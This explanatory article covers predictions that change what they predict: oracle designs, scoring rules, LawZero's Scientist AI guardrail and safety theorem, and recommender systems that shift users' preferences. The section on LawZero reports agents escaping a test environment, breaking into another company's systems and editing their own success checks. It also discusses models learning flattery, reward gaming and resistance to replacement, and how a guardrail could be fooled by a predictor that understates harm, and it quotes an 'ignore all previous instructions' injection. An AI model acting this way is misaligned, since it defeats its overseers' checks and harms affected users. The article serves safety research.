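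Much of the later research tries to find the optimal model. For instance, *Outside the Echo Chamber*, a 2021 paper on minimising performative risk, shows that a stable model's loss can exceed the optimal model's by any amount. Seeking the optimal model makes sense when the loss measures something people care about, such as the cost of bad loans. It is a doubtful aim for an oracle, because some of the reduction in loss comes from changing the event instead of describing it.

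### The bank run

Suppose a newspaper publishes an AI's forecast of the probability of a run on a certain bank, in which customers rush to withdraw their money. If the forecast is below 0.5, readers stay calm and the probability of a run is 0.1. Otherwise they panic and the probability is 0.95.

| Published forecast | Probability of a run afterwards | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.0900 |
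| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.1300 |
| 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.2500 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.0475 |

Two forecasts, 0.1 and 0.95, are self-consistent, so their error term is zero. The remaining loss is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for the calm forecast and 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 for the alarming one. The alarming forecast has roughly half the loss because it makes the outcome easier to predict. The calculation doesn't include the depositors' savings. A developer who tests many predictors on banks like this one and keeps the one with the lowest loss will therefore keep one that causes runs. Checking its record won't reveal the problem, because runs do follow 95% of its forecasts of 0.95.

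Either forecast influences the readers, but whether the system steers them depends on how it arrived at that forecast. In contrast to the developer's selection, a predictor that only learns from what happens after its own forecasts ends up at 0.1 or 0.95 because of where it started. If it starts at 0.1, there is no panic at the bank and the data confirm the forecast, and the data likewise confirm 0.95 if it starts there.

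We can apply the causal test by changing the effects of the forecasts. Suppose a partial guarantee on deposits lowers the probability of a run during a panic from 0.95 to 0.7. An accurate alarming forecast now has an expected loss of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, which is more than the calm forecast's 0.09, so selection for low loss switches to the calm forecast. The predictor that learned to answer 0.1 still gives that answer.

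If the learning predictor had started at 0.95, it would move to 0.7 after the guarantee, so its output would also change with its effects. But it would only be responding to what happens after the answer it already gives, and the panic would continue. Selection for low loss compares what different answers would bring about, which turns influence into steering. To detect steering, a tester has to vary what would follow the answers that the system doesn't give.

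In this example, the influence on events comes from the developer's selection. A predictor with fixed internal numbers might go on forecasting 0.95 after the guarantee, like the thermostat that keeps switching on a rewired heater. Nobody needs to intend the result. Ordinary training on historical data doesn't reward influence, because the outcomes have already happened, but *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists other ways such influence could arise. A model might learn to search through possible answers for the one with the best expected score. Newspapers might select for influence by buying whichever forecaster has the best record. A model that learned only from the past might, once in use, detect that its answers now affect its score. Or developers might build powerful models by some process other than gradually adjusting their numbers to reduce the loss.

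### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke designed a *counterfactual oracle* to remove this reward. After the system produces an answer, a random process decides whether to hide it. In most cases the process doesn't hide the answer. The system then shuts down with a reward of zero, and only afterwards do people read what it wrote. In the remaining cases, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call erasures, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic program waits to see what happens and scores the answer against it. The reward is

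$$R=I_E\,S(F,o)$$

where $o$ is the answer, $F$ is the quantity in question, $S$ is a score for accuracy, and $I_E$ is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. The best answer is then the expected value of $F$ in a world where nobody reads the answer.

If the bank's customers stay calm when no forecast appears, the best answer is 0.1. The newspaper prints it, the customers stay calm, and the forecast is right. Publishing an answer of 0.95 would still cause a panic, but the oracle would get no reward from the panic, and the best answer would still be 0.1 whatever happened after a published 0.95. The oracle therefore has no incentive to influence events, which *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) shows with a causal graph in which no path leads from the actual world to the oracle's reward. Its forecasts still influence events, because people read them and act on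 them. So a designer can remove the reward for steering events without making the system useless, a possibility that the argument from interaction leaves out. This doesn't prove that a trained system will have no other goals.

The design has drawbacks. The oracle learns only from erasures, so if it hides one answer in a hundred, it learns nothing from the other 99. The question has to be precise enough for a program to check the result, and the program must be impossible to manipulate. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, people must carry out the treatment during an erasure, without having seen the answer. They also must not ask a second oracle the same question when the first answer is erased. The first oracle's prediction could take this into account, and would then describe a world in which people have read the second oracle's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*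 (2021) avoids real erasures with a variant in which they happen only in the world model the system uses for planning.

An answer may also become wrong once people read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 imaginary companies. When nobody read the forecasts, profits ranged from 0 to 25. When investors read a forecast, the company earned 70% of what it would have made otherwise, plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 received a forecast of 6 and then earned 7.8. Only a forecast of 10.5 would have been correct after publication. The network's error fell to zero on unread forecasts but not on published ones.

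Heitzig objects that a counterfactual answer describes the wrong world, because anyone who has read it knows that its premise is false. This is a serious problem for an investor who wants to know what the company will actually earn, but it matters less for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that they can keep from coming true. A health minister who hopes to stop a disease can use a forecast of how far it would spread if nobody acted on the forecast.

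Armstrong and O'Rourke also propose a low-bandwidth oracle, which may choose only from a short list of answers that people consider safe. This would stop an oracle from writing a persuasive plea for its release, but it wouldn't prevent the bank run, since a single number can start one. They acknowledge this and warn against asking such an oracle questions where giving an answer can make an unlikely outcome likely.

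### What scoring rules can guarantee

If people want a forecast to be accurate once they have read it, they need to reward its accuracy after publication. The usual tool is a *proper scoring rule*, which gives a forecaster the best expected score for reporting her true belief. Examples include the Brier loss (with the sign reversed) and the logarithmic score, which developers use to train language models. Reporting her true belief is guaranteed to earn the best expected score only if the report doesn't affect the event.

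In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) studied forecasts that can influence the events they predict. They count a report as honest if it matches what the forecaster believes will happen once she has made it. A scoring rule is strictly proper if, when the report doesn't affect the event, only the forecaster's true belief gets the best expected score. For every such rule, they prove that there are situations in which a dishonest report beats the only honest one when the report does affect the event. They also show that if the readers' reaction is a smooth function drawn at random, then under fairly mild conditions the probability that the best-scoring report is honest is zero, leaving aside reports of complete certainty.

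For the Brier loss and two outcomes, the size of the error equals the strength of the influence times the forecast's distance from one half, unless the best report is 0 or 1. The coin forecast of 0.833 was off by 0.2 × 0.333, or 0.067. In the bank-run example, the best forecast was accurate only because a slightly different forecast would not have changed the readers' behaviour.

In Oesterheld and colleagues' version of the bank run, the probability of a run rises smoothly with the forecast, and the accurate forecasts are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Under their formula, a forecaster minimizes expected Brier loss by announcing that a run is certain. That forecast brings the probability of a run to 0.946, so it overstates the risk it creates, but its expected loss is 0.054, compared with 0.09 for an honest forecast of 0.9.

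A different scoring rule can help with yes-or-no questions. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if there is a known limit to how strongly forecasts affect events, a designer can choose a rule that keeps the best-scoring report as close to accurate as desired. But the rule has to penalise errors vastly more at some probabilities than at others. They compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents near one half. The rule also favours either the highest or the lowest of the accurate forecasts, so a designer who wanted it to favour the calm answer would have to know beforehand which outcome was better. With three or more outcomes, they prove that no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. In simulations with five outcomes and the Brier loss, the reported probabilities were on average a distance of 0.10 from the resulting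 ones.

Boeken and colleagues suggest removing the second term of the Brier loss, $p(1-p)$, and scoring only the error. A forecast of 0.1 and a forecast of 0.95 would then both have a loss of zero, and a forecaster would gain nothing from the panic. But nobody knows $p$, and estimating $p(1-p)$ without bias requires at least two outcomes that follow the same forecast in the same conditions. A single bank provides only one outcome, so the newspaper would have to group together several similar banks.

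Another approach is to ask for conditional forecasts, such as "0.1 if customers stay calm, 0.95 if they panic". These stay true whatever the newspaper prints, provided that the forecast affects the bank only through the customers' reaction. But they give the forecaster a new way to steer decisions. In an example that Boeken and colleagues adapt from Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm, a decision-maker must choose between two actions that succeed with probabilities 0.5 and 0.25. If the forecaster is honest, she takes the first, and his expected Brier loss is 0.25. If he claims that the first would succeed with probability only 0.2, she takes the second, and his expected loss falls to about 0.19. She can't discover the lie from the outcome because she never tries the first action. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules cannot rule out such incentives in general.

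Hudson proposes using two or more forecasters and scoring each one relative to the others. If a forecaster's lie leads the decision-maker to choose an action with a more predictable outcome, every forecaster can predict that outcome more easily, so the liar gains no advantage. The decision-maker also believes the most favourable forecast for each action, so one forecaster cannot hide a good option by giving it a bad forecast. Hudson proves that in equilibrium the decision-maker takes the best action and gets honest forecasts about it. In a toy experiment, this kind of training also removed manipulative behaviour that a model had already learned. But the main proof assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities, and real forecasters would disagree.

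### Choosing between accurate answers

An honest oracle still has to publish either 0.1 or 0.95 in the bank-run example. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that methods such as repeated retraining can reach an accurate forecast without favouring it for its effects. Which forecast the oracle reaches depends on its starting point. The oracle then no longer steers events, but its forecast could still accidentally cause a panic that harms the bank's customers.

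Heitzig argues that designers should remove this choice but not the influence, since people consult an oracle because they want its answer to affect what they do. His oracle reports a set of probabilities, using a rule fixed in advance. The set starts with the event's probability if the oracle gives no answer. The oracle then works out how readers would react to that set, or to any part of it, adds the resulting probabilities, and repeats this until nothing new appears. If the bank's customers are calm without a forecast, the set contains only 0.1, because publishing 0.1 keeps them calm. If they are already panicking, it contains only 0.95. If readers react more gradually, a simpler version of the rule gives, under a mild assumption about the direction of their reactions, an interval from the no-forecast probability to the value that repeated retraining would reach.

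The basic rule can omit an accurate forecast, such as 0.95 when the bank is calm, so Heitzig also offers a variant that includes every accurate forecast. Separate software with explicit, audited criteria could instead make the choice, as *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes for a predictor whose training ignores the consequences of its answers. Heitzig's scheme leaves the oracle no choice, but the oracle must estimate how people would react to every answer it might give, including those it never publishes, and a system would need the same knowledge to manipulate its readers.

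## LawZero's predictor, built to have no stake in outcomes

LawZero, a nonprofit in Montréal, wants to train a predictor so that it never gains anything by influencing events. Its design, Scientist AI, is the most developed attempt to remove steering from an AI system. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed the design in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, calling it "non-agentic by design". They said it could help human scientists and act as a guardrail around AI agents, and they expected more data and computing power to make it both more capable and safer. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero a few months later, in June 2025, with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* presented the mathematical argument for the design in July 2026.

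### Where unintended goals could come from

LawZero wants to prevent *implicit agency*, which is goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified and that may not show in what a system writes. In one case, which OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, two of its models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, as reported in The Indian Express' *Godfather of AI calls OpenAI-linked AI agent data breach ‘deeply concerning’*. Two months later, Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* traced such behaviour to the two stages of training.

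In the first stage, a model learns to imitate human text. People write in pursuit of goals, so a model that imitates them picks up the ways they persuade, deceive and protect themselves. Such imitation can amount to steering. For example, a model that continues a story about a blackmailer has to write what the blackmailer would do, and if the story makes clear that a threat would fail, a good continuation will have the blackmailer try something else.

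In the second stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for solving problems with checkable answers, completing tasks with tools, and behaving in ways that human raters approve of. Bengio writes that the model afterwards keeps behaving as if the rewards were still coming. Raters often prefer text that tells them what they want to hear, so the model learns to flatter. A model can also learn to raise its score without doing what the score was meant to measure. TuttoTech's *Yoshua Bengio mette in guardia dagli agenti IA* (2026) reports that Bengio cites an analysis of the Hugging Face incident in which the agents found out how to modify files that determined whether they had succeeded.

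Bengio offers these explanations as hypotheses, and some behaviour fits more than one of them. A model might resist being replaced because staying in operation helps with almost any goal, or because human writing is full of characters who want to survive. LawZero therefore needs to address both imitation and reward, and its design has a separate remedy for each.

### Learning from claims without adopting them

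The Scientist AI predictor takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the statement is "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and the answer is 0.05. A language model instead gives probabilities for which words come next. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) points out that if the internet filled up with the sentence "the Earth is flat", a language model trained on it would tend to claim that the Earth is flat.

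LawZero's remedy is *contextualisation*. Before training, software turns every piece of text into either a statement of fact or a record of who said what, where and when. Only direct measurements, the output of computer programs and proved theorems become statements of fact. For instance, the dataset would not state that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward, but it could truthfully record that the Flat Earth Society made this false claim in 2025.

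The predictor then has to work out which claims are true. A second component, the Explainer, proposes reasons why somebody made a claim, and one of them must always be that the claim is true. The predictor gives each reason a probability, and training favours explanations that account for the records. Suppose researchers in several countries write that a compound has a certain property. A single fact about the compound would explain all their papers, whereas a system that only imitated them would have to learn each author's habits separately. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* assumes that facts will usually provide the better explanation. This is plausible for chemistry, but a shared error can also explain why many people say the same thing, so the predictor will need other evidence to distinguish facts from shared errors.

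The target of training is what Bayes' rule implies about a statement $y$ in a context $x$:

$$P_n(y\mid x)=P_0(y\mid x,D_n)$$

Here $D_n$ is a fixed dataset of $n$ records, and $P_0$ is a prior, the probabilities before seeing any records. The prior might favour simpler causal models of the world. The training loss $J$ must be zero if all the predictor's answers match $P_n$ and positive otherwise. A predictor that approximates $P_n$ can still be wrong, but the paper calls it honest because $P_n$ depends on the prior and the evidence, not on the consequences of giving an answer.

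### Consequence invariance

As the bank-run example showed, a predictor can be accurate and still influence events. LawZero's second remedy is *consequence invariance*, which means that nothing in training may reward, penalise or select a predictor because of what follows from releasing its answers. Developers also may not choose between two versions by comparing their errors after release. If a newspaper prints a forecast and a bank run follows, developers can include the run as an ordinary record in the dataset for a later predictor, but they can't use it to adjust the current one. The rule doesn't bind the laboratory's customers, so the market could still favour predictors that influence events.

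The predictor can still answer questions about its own effects, such as "If the newspaper prints 0.95, will there be a run?" During training, the printed number counts as a value someone set from outside, so it can change the predictor's estimates about the future but not about the past. In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues described getting accurate answers to such questions as an open problem.

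The July paper also defines consequence invariance mathematically, using symmetry. In one example, a marker starts at 0 on a number line. At each step, it moves right with whatever probability the published forecast gives, as long as that is between 0.25 and 0.75. Every forecast in this range is perfectly accurate, so none is better than another on accuracy. A predictor could therefore steer the marker to 5 without losing accuracy, by forecasting 0.75 whenever the marker was to the left of 5 and 0.25 whenever it was to the right.

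Nothing known beforehand distinguishes left from right, so a consequence-invariant predictor must treat the line and its mirror image alike. If it forecasts 0.75 at position 3, it must forecast 0.25 at position −3. The predictor that steers towards 5 forecasts 0.75 at both positions, so it is not consequence-invariant.

However, a predictor that steers towards 0 does meet the definition, because mirroring leaves 0 unchanged. The definition therefore only rules out steering towards an outcome that has an equally likely counterpart. Real outcomes rarely have an obvious one. A bank run and a quiet day, for example, differ in probability and in almost all their consequences. The paper acknowledges that the protection depends on how many such symmetries exist, which it does not analyse, and that outsiders would find the property hard to test. The plainer rule about training signals may be more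 useful in practice, because developers can check it by reading their own training code.

### A guardrail made from the predictor

Separate code, called the scaffold, decides what to do with the predictor's answers. Before releasing one, it asks the predictor how likely a certain harm is if the answer goes out and how likely it is otherwise. The designers choose the harm, $H$, and a threshold, $\alpha$. The scaffold withholds the answer if

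$$\mathrm{logit}\,Q(H\mid\text{release})-\mathrm{logit}\,Q(H\mid\text{withhold})\ge\alpha$$

where $Q$ is the predictor's probability and $\mathrm{logit}\,p=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ is the log-odds. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor gives the steps a 55% chance of working and estimates a 30% chance of harm if the user learns this. If the chance of harm would otherwise be 1%, releasing the answer raises the log-odds from −4.60 to −0.85, or by 3.75, and any sensible threshold would block it. Adding "ignore all previous instructions" to the question should not help the user, because the system treats this only as evidence that somebody wrote those words.

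The same predictor provides the answer and judges whether it is dangerous, which is an obvious weakness. A predictor that steered outcomes could let its own harmful answers through by understating the harm. The paper's main theorem is about how likely training is to produce a predictor like that.

### The safety theorem

The theorem starts from a limit, $A_{\text{safe}}$, on how much the system may raise the log-odds of the harm over its whole period of use, compared with a system that never answers. A predictor is *dangerous* if it would exceed this limit despite the guardrail. Since nobody knows the true probabilities, the definition uses $P_n$, the best estimate from the evidence.

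Next, the paper sorts all possible predictors into narrow bands, so that those in the same band have about the same loss. Before training, the network's internal numbers are random, and some fraction of the random networks in each band would be dangerous. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest such fraction. Training may increase it, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is an upper limit on how many times larger it can become in any band. The theorem is that, at every step $t$ of training,

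$$\nu_t(\text{dangerous})\le C_{\text{bad}}\,R_{\text{shell}}$$

where $\nu_t$ is the probability distribution over the predictors that training might have produced by then. The proof is short. In each band, the dangerous fraction is at most $R_{\text{shell}}$ before training and so at most $C_{\text{bad}}R_{\text{shell}}$ afterwards, and an average over the bands cannot be larger than that. If at most one predictor in a billion were dangerous in any band, and training made them at most a thousand times more common, the probability of getting a dangerous one would be at most one in a million.

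This is reassuring only if the two numbers are small enough. The paper argues that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In its example, a mental-health chatbot gradually harms 100 users by sending each of them 100 dangerous replies, and its guardrail would have to misjudge all 10,000. If one predictor in a hundred made each error, and the errors were independent, the fraction of predictors making all of them would be $0.01^{10{,}000}$, or $10^{-20{,}000}$.

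The paper calls this number illustrative, and the theorem does not assume independence. But the number is a poor guide to neural networks, because their errors often have a common cause. A predictor that had learned to treat agreeing with a distressed user as harmless might misjudge all 10,000 replies at once. If one predictor in a hundred had learned this, the dangerous fraction would be about one in a hundred. An appendix notes more generally that dangerous predictors may not be rare if harmful errors barely affect the loss.

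Consequence invariance is supposed to keep the other number, $C_{\text{bad}}$, small. If a predictor is never rewarded for its effects, training does not directly favour dangerous predictors. However, the proof of the theorem doesn't use consequence invariance, so the same inequality would hold for a chatbot trained on its users' approval, as long as $C_{\text{bad}}$ was finite, though it might be enormous. The case that training is safe therefore rests on an informal argument that $C_{\text{bad}}$ is small, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ cannot be computed in practice. Researchers could look for evidence by training many predictors and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar losses. According to the paper, finding many would refute the claim that they are rare, but finding none would not prove it.

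The paper offers a simpler result for readers who doubt the argument about $C_{\text{bad}}$. With enough computing power, the predictor approaches $P_n$, so the system becomes as safe as one that uses $P_n$. That safety still depends on the guardrail working over the whole period of use, which checking each answer separately does not guarantee. If the threshold is 0.1 and each answer raises the log-odds of a harm by 0.01, the guardrail will release every answer. A thousand such answers could raise the log-odds by 10, which would turn a risk of 1 in 22,000 into an even chance.

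### Idealised assumptions and untested parts

The accuracy argument assumes that the prior includes a correct causal model of the world, that the data are sufficient to identify it, and that nobody has selected the data to push predictions towards harm. It also assumes ever more data and computing power, because exact Bayesian calculation is usually infeasible. These assumptions are common in learning theory, but a real predictor would always fall short of $P_n$ by some unknown amount.

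The designers also have to define harm. LawZero writes that its training does not make the predictor sycophantic or scheming, but does not make it virtuous either. The predictor can estimate whether an action would violate a moral principle, but it has no tendency to uphold the principle. The paper concedes that a definition of harm good enough to withstand optimisation would arguably already solve the alignment problem. It also assumes that withholding an answer is safe, which may be false if a doctor needs one in an emergency. The theorem does not cover misuse, honest mistakes or interactions between several predictors.

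The July paper reports no experiments and lists requirements for contextualisation, but gives no finished algorithm. Fornasiere and colleagues wrote in March that work was under way, with tests of each component at increasing scales. When LawZero launched, Bengio planned to demonstrate the method with open-source models and then seek the resources to train at the scale of the leading systems, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. He said a guardrail needs to be at least as smart as the agent it monitors.

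This plan makes the early evidence harder to interpret. The July design does not start from an existing language model, although the paper says that experiments that do could still be informative. An existing model has already learned to imitate people, so if it behaved badly after LawZero's training, that earlier learning might be the cause. Good behavior still wouldn't show researchers whether the method works when a model is trained from scratch.

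### Influence and the choice between accurate answers

LawZero accepts that the predictor will influence its readers, so the argument from interaction is not an objection to this design. The paper's model of the world includes a variable for every released answer so that the predictor can forecast these effects. Fornasiere and colleagues say that agency rests on affordances (the actions available to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence, each a matter of degree. They want to limit the first two, which is compatible with a predictor that affects people every time it answers. They claim only that training gives the predictor no incentive to choose answers for their effects.

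LawZero sometimes overstates the claim. In a footnote, it says that a system "cares" about consequences if they influence its outputs in some way. By that definition, the predictor "cares" whenever somebody asks about its effects. If bank customers became less likely to panic, for example, it should give a lower probability for "Will printing 0.95 cause a run?" But it would be reporting an effect rather than choosing an answer in order to produce one.

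When a forecast affects the event it predicts, the scaffold tries to release a self-consistent forecast, but in the bank-run example both 0.1 and 0.95 qualify. Fornasiere and colleagues suggested choosing without regard to consequences, for instance by taking the forecast that commits least about the future. If that means the one closer to 0.5, the newspaper would print 0.1 and its readers would stay calm. But if the two self-consistent forecasts were 0.02 and 0.9, the newspaper would print 0.9 under the same rule and cause a run.

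The July paper would let the scaffold choose the forecast with the lower predicted risk of harm. This would prevent the run if the designers had counted bank runs as a harm. The choice would also be steering, because the scaffold would choose the other forecast if their effects were reversed. When several forecasts would be accurate, there is no longer a training incentive to favour one for its effects, but people still have to decide which outcome they prefer and write that into the code.

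### Whether the whole system is an agent

Even the basic guardrail selects outputs for their effects. If somebody invented an antidote to the toxin, the scaffold might release an answer it would have withheld before. So the predictor and guardrail together steer outcomes, though only by withholding answers. The paper says the guardrail is sensitive to consequences by design.

A scaffold could do much more than this. It could ask the predictor how likely each of a thousand plans is to increase a company's sales, then carry out the plan rated most likely to succeed. That system would be an AI agent, even though the predictor was never rewarded for sales in training. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* accepts that a system can be agentic even when its predictor is not, and leaves the safety of such systems to future work. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, recorded in April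 2026, Bengio presented Scientist AI as a guardrail at first and later as a basis for agents.

An advantage over an ordinary AI agent is that people can read the goal in the code. An auditor could see that the system is maximising sales, whereas she might never find the goals that a language model learned from imitation and rewards, which are encoded in its internal numbers. But a readable goal can still be dangerous, because the most effective sales plan might do harm that the designers forgot to include in $H$.

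### Hidden goals and responsibility

Critics of non-agentic designs worry that training might produce a network that has its own goal and predicts well only because doing so serves that goal. LawZero replies that such a network could do harm in only two ways. Its goal might show up in the Explainer's statements, where people could find it. Otherwise, the network would have to keep making coordinated errors about harm. Such errors increase the loss, and the theorem is meant to make them unlikely.

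This argument is less convincing for a network that answers well during training and errs only after release. The loss in the theorem covers every question in a fixed set, but real training can sample only some of them. The predictor keeps no memory between questions, which makes a long-running plan harder, but the content or date of a question might still reveal that the system is in use. The paper also acknowledges that a network may contain beliefs it cannot put into words, and that the Explainer would not reveal them.

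Another objection is that useful AI has to search for information and run experiments, so a pure predictor could not compete with agents. LawZero would let the scaffold use tools, and would score any learned part that chooses tools by whether it improves the predictions. Training the predictor itself on the results of its actions would again reward it for influence, which the design is meant to prevent.

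Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, objects to the way Bengio describes the problem. The Indian Express quotes her response to his comments on the Hugging Face incident. She wrote that calling an AI agent reckless is a category error. In her view, an artefact has no purposes apart from the specification, incentives and tests that its developers chose. She argues that talking about what a model wants makes such incidents look inevitable, and that the remedy should include compulsory testing and liability for the companies.

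Bengio addresses part of this complaint in his September post, where he writes that "seek" is shorthand for a mechanism, as in "a plant seeks sunlight", and that using such words does not excuse developers. He and Dignum seem to agree that the behaviour comes from how companies train their models, which is a reason both to change the training and to hold the companies responsible. Dignum's point about responsibility would also apply to Scientist AI, because its developers would choose the prior, the dataset, the definition of harm and the threshold for withholding an answer.

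## Recommender systems that change what their users want

A recommender system chooses which posts, videos or products to show somebody, and in what order. Few people call one an agent, because it only sorts a list. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes how most large platforms do the sorting. A model estimates how likely a user is to click on, like or comment on each post. Software multiplies each estimate by a weight, adds up the results for each post, and puts the posts with the highest totals at the top. The industry calls clicks, likes, comments and viewing time *engagement*.

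A recommender's ranking can change the behaviour it predicts. Suppose a recommender shows chess videos to a man who has only watched football. He watches a few and begins to enjoy chess. The platform records what he watches, developers train the next model on the record, and the new model shows him more chess. The record would look much the same if he had always liked chess but had never been offered any. So a recommender can get more clicks either by learning what people like or by changing it, and the clicks alone don't show which has happened. The loop also distorts companies' tests. As *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025) points out, a company usually tries a new model on a few users while the old one still shapes what is popular and what creators make.

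Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied this loop on a large short-video platform. The platform ran a campaign of videos in which celebrities told viewers to get some sleep, and it ranked these videos higher between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random group of users. During the campaign week, that group's late-night use was 14.75% higher than the control group's, and its overall use was 2.18% higher. Use stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended. Luo and colleagues think the recommender had previously shown some users too little celebrity content to detect that they liked it. These users' responses to the sleep reminders supplied the missing data, and the recommender then showed them more celebrities. If this is right, the campaign revealed a taste people already had, so the experiment is good evidence of a feedback loop but not of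 a change in what users want.

Three easily confused claims about recommender systems each need their own evidence: that rankings affect users, that training can reward a recommender for changing users, and that recommenders now in use choose posts in order to change users.

### Effects on real users

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with 1,256 X users during the 2024 US presidential campaign. They changed people's feeds through a browser extension, so they did not need X's help. A language model picked out posts expressing antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for political violence, or hostility towards the other party. The extension moved these posts down for some participants and added more of them for others, while control groups kept their usual feeds.

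*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports that after a week, people who saw fewer hostile posts rated the opposing party 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group did, on a scale from 0 to 100. People who saw more of them rated it 2.48 degrees colder. The 95% confidence intervals run from 0.15 to 4.06 and from −4.79 to −0.17, so the true effects could be tiny or about twice these estimates. About three quarters of the participants said they noticed no difference in their experience of X.

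Piccardi and colleagues tested ranking changes they had designed themselves, whereas Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) studied X's own ranking in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 American users to spend about seven weeks on either X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm shifted opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, 25% of those who switched thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed. Switching did not measurably change their dislike of the opposing party.

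Switching the algorithm off had no measurable effect on political opinions. Gauthier and colleagues attribute this to the algorithm having led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts then still appeared in their chronological feeds. They estimate that seven weeks of the algorithm raised the share of posts from conservative accounts in a user's *chronological* feed by 9 percentage points. This feedback loop, which depends on users' own decisions, may also explain why experiments on Facebook and Instagram in 2020 found no political effect from replacing the ranked feed with a chronological one. However, people who had chosen the chronological feed before the experiment may have differed from the others in ways the survey didn't measure.

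Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X at once, with 9,386 people over six months. One ranking moved compassionate or well-reasoned posts up and insults and outrage down, and another added news from a politically balanced set of sources. On average, the five reduced the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party by 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. On an index that also included friendships across party lines, the reduction was only 0.027 standard deviations. They found no effect on well-being or knowledge of the news, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

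So rankings do affect users, although the average effects on political attitudes are small. Surveys of individuals may miss some of the effect. Gauthier and colleagues found no change in individuals' polarisation, but *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), which models a whole debate, finds that a chronological feed makes the debate less segregated. No design could remove a feed's influence on its users, because every feed has some order. Even a chronological feed favours whoever posts most often.

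### How training can reward changing users

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) uses a very simple test to study when a model would learn to exploit its effects on its own future data. At each step, a program guesses two random numbers, each zero on average, and its penalty is the squared error. The best guess for both is therefore 0. But guessing above 0.5 for the second number makes the first number exactly 0 at the next step.

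Suppose both numbers normally have a variance of 1. A program that always guesses 0 for both has an expected penalty of 1 + 1 = 2 per step. A program that always guesses 0 for the first number and just over 0.5 for the second has no penalty on the first. Its worse guess for the second raises the expected penalty there to about 1.25, but its total is still lower because it has made its own task easier.

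Ordinary supervised learning didn't find this strategy. It adjusts each guess to reduce the error on the current number, and raising the second guess only increases that error. The benefit is an easier first number one step later, and nothing in the calculation connects that to the earlier guess. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many copies of the program side by side and at intervals replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. A copy that guesses above 0.5 keeps getting easy numbers, so its penalty is low and the outer loop copies it. With large populations, the programs often ended up guessing above 0.5, although the penalty was calculated the same way as before.

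Avoiding an outer loop is not a complete safeguard. In a related test, a program that learned from rewards was supposed to consider only the immediate one, but in three of five runs without an outer loop, it learned to sacrifice immediate reward for later reward. The program tended to repeat its actions, so it often took the action that improved the next step when conditions were already good. As a result, that action seemed to bring more immediate reward than it did.

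Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called *context swapping*, which moves each program to a different copy of the environment after every step. Another program then benefits from its manipulation, so the outer loop is less likely to select for manipulation. This worked well in the simple tests, apart from some with small populations. It did not work well in a simulated news recommender, where users became more interested in topics they read about and used the service less if they disliked their recommendations. There, population-based training made predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests more and changed the mix of users faster. Krueger and colleagues had built these effects into the simulation, so its results are evidence about training methods, not about how easily real people change.

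Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed checking how a recommender would change users' preferences before it is deployed. They train a model of users on records of what people saw and chose, let the new recommender interact with this model, and measure how the simulated preferences change. To decide which changes are suspicious, they compare the result with the preferences people started with and those they would have developed if the recommendations had been random. They then train the recommender with a penalty for showing content that people would have found unappealing under either set of preferences.

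The researchers tested the idea on artificial users whose true preferences they knew. The table gives the total engagement value of the items users chose, measured first by their preferences at the time and then by each baseline.

| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Starting preferences | Preferences after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
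| Trained for long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Trained for long-term engagement, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

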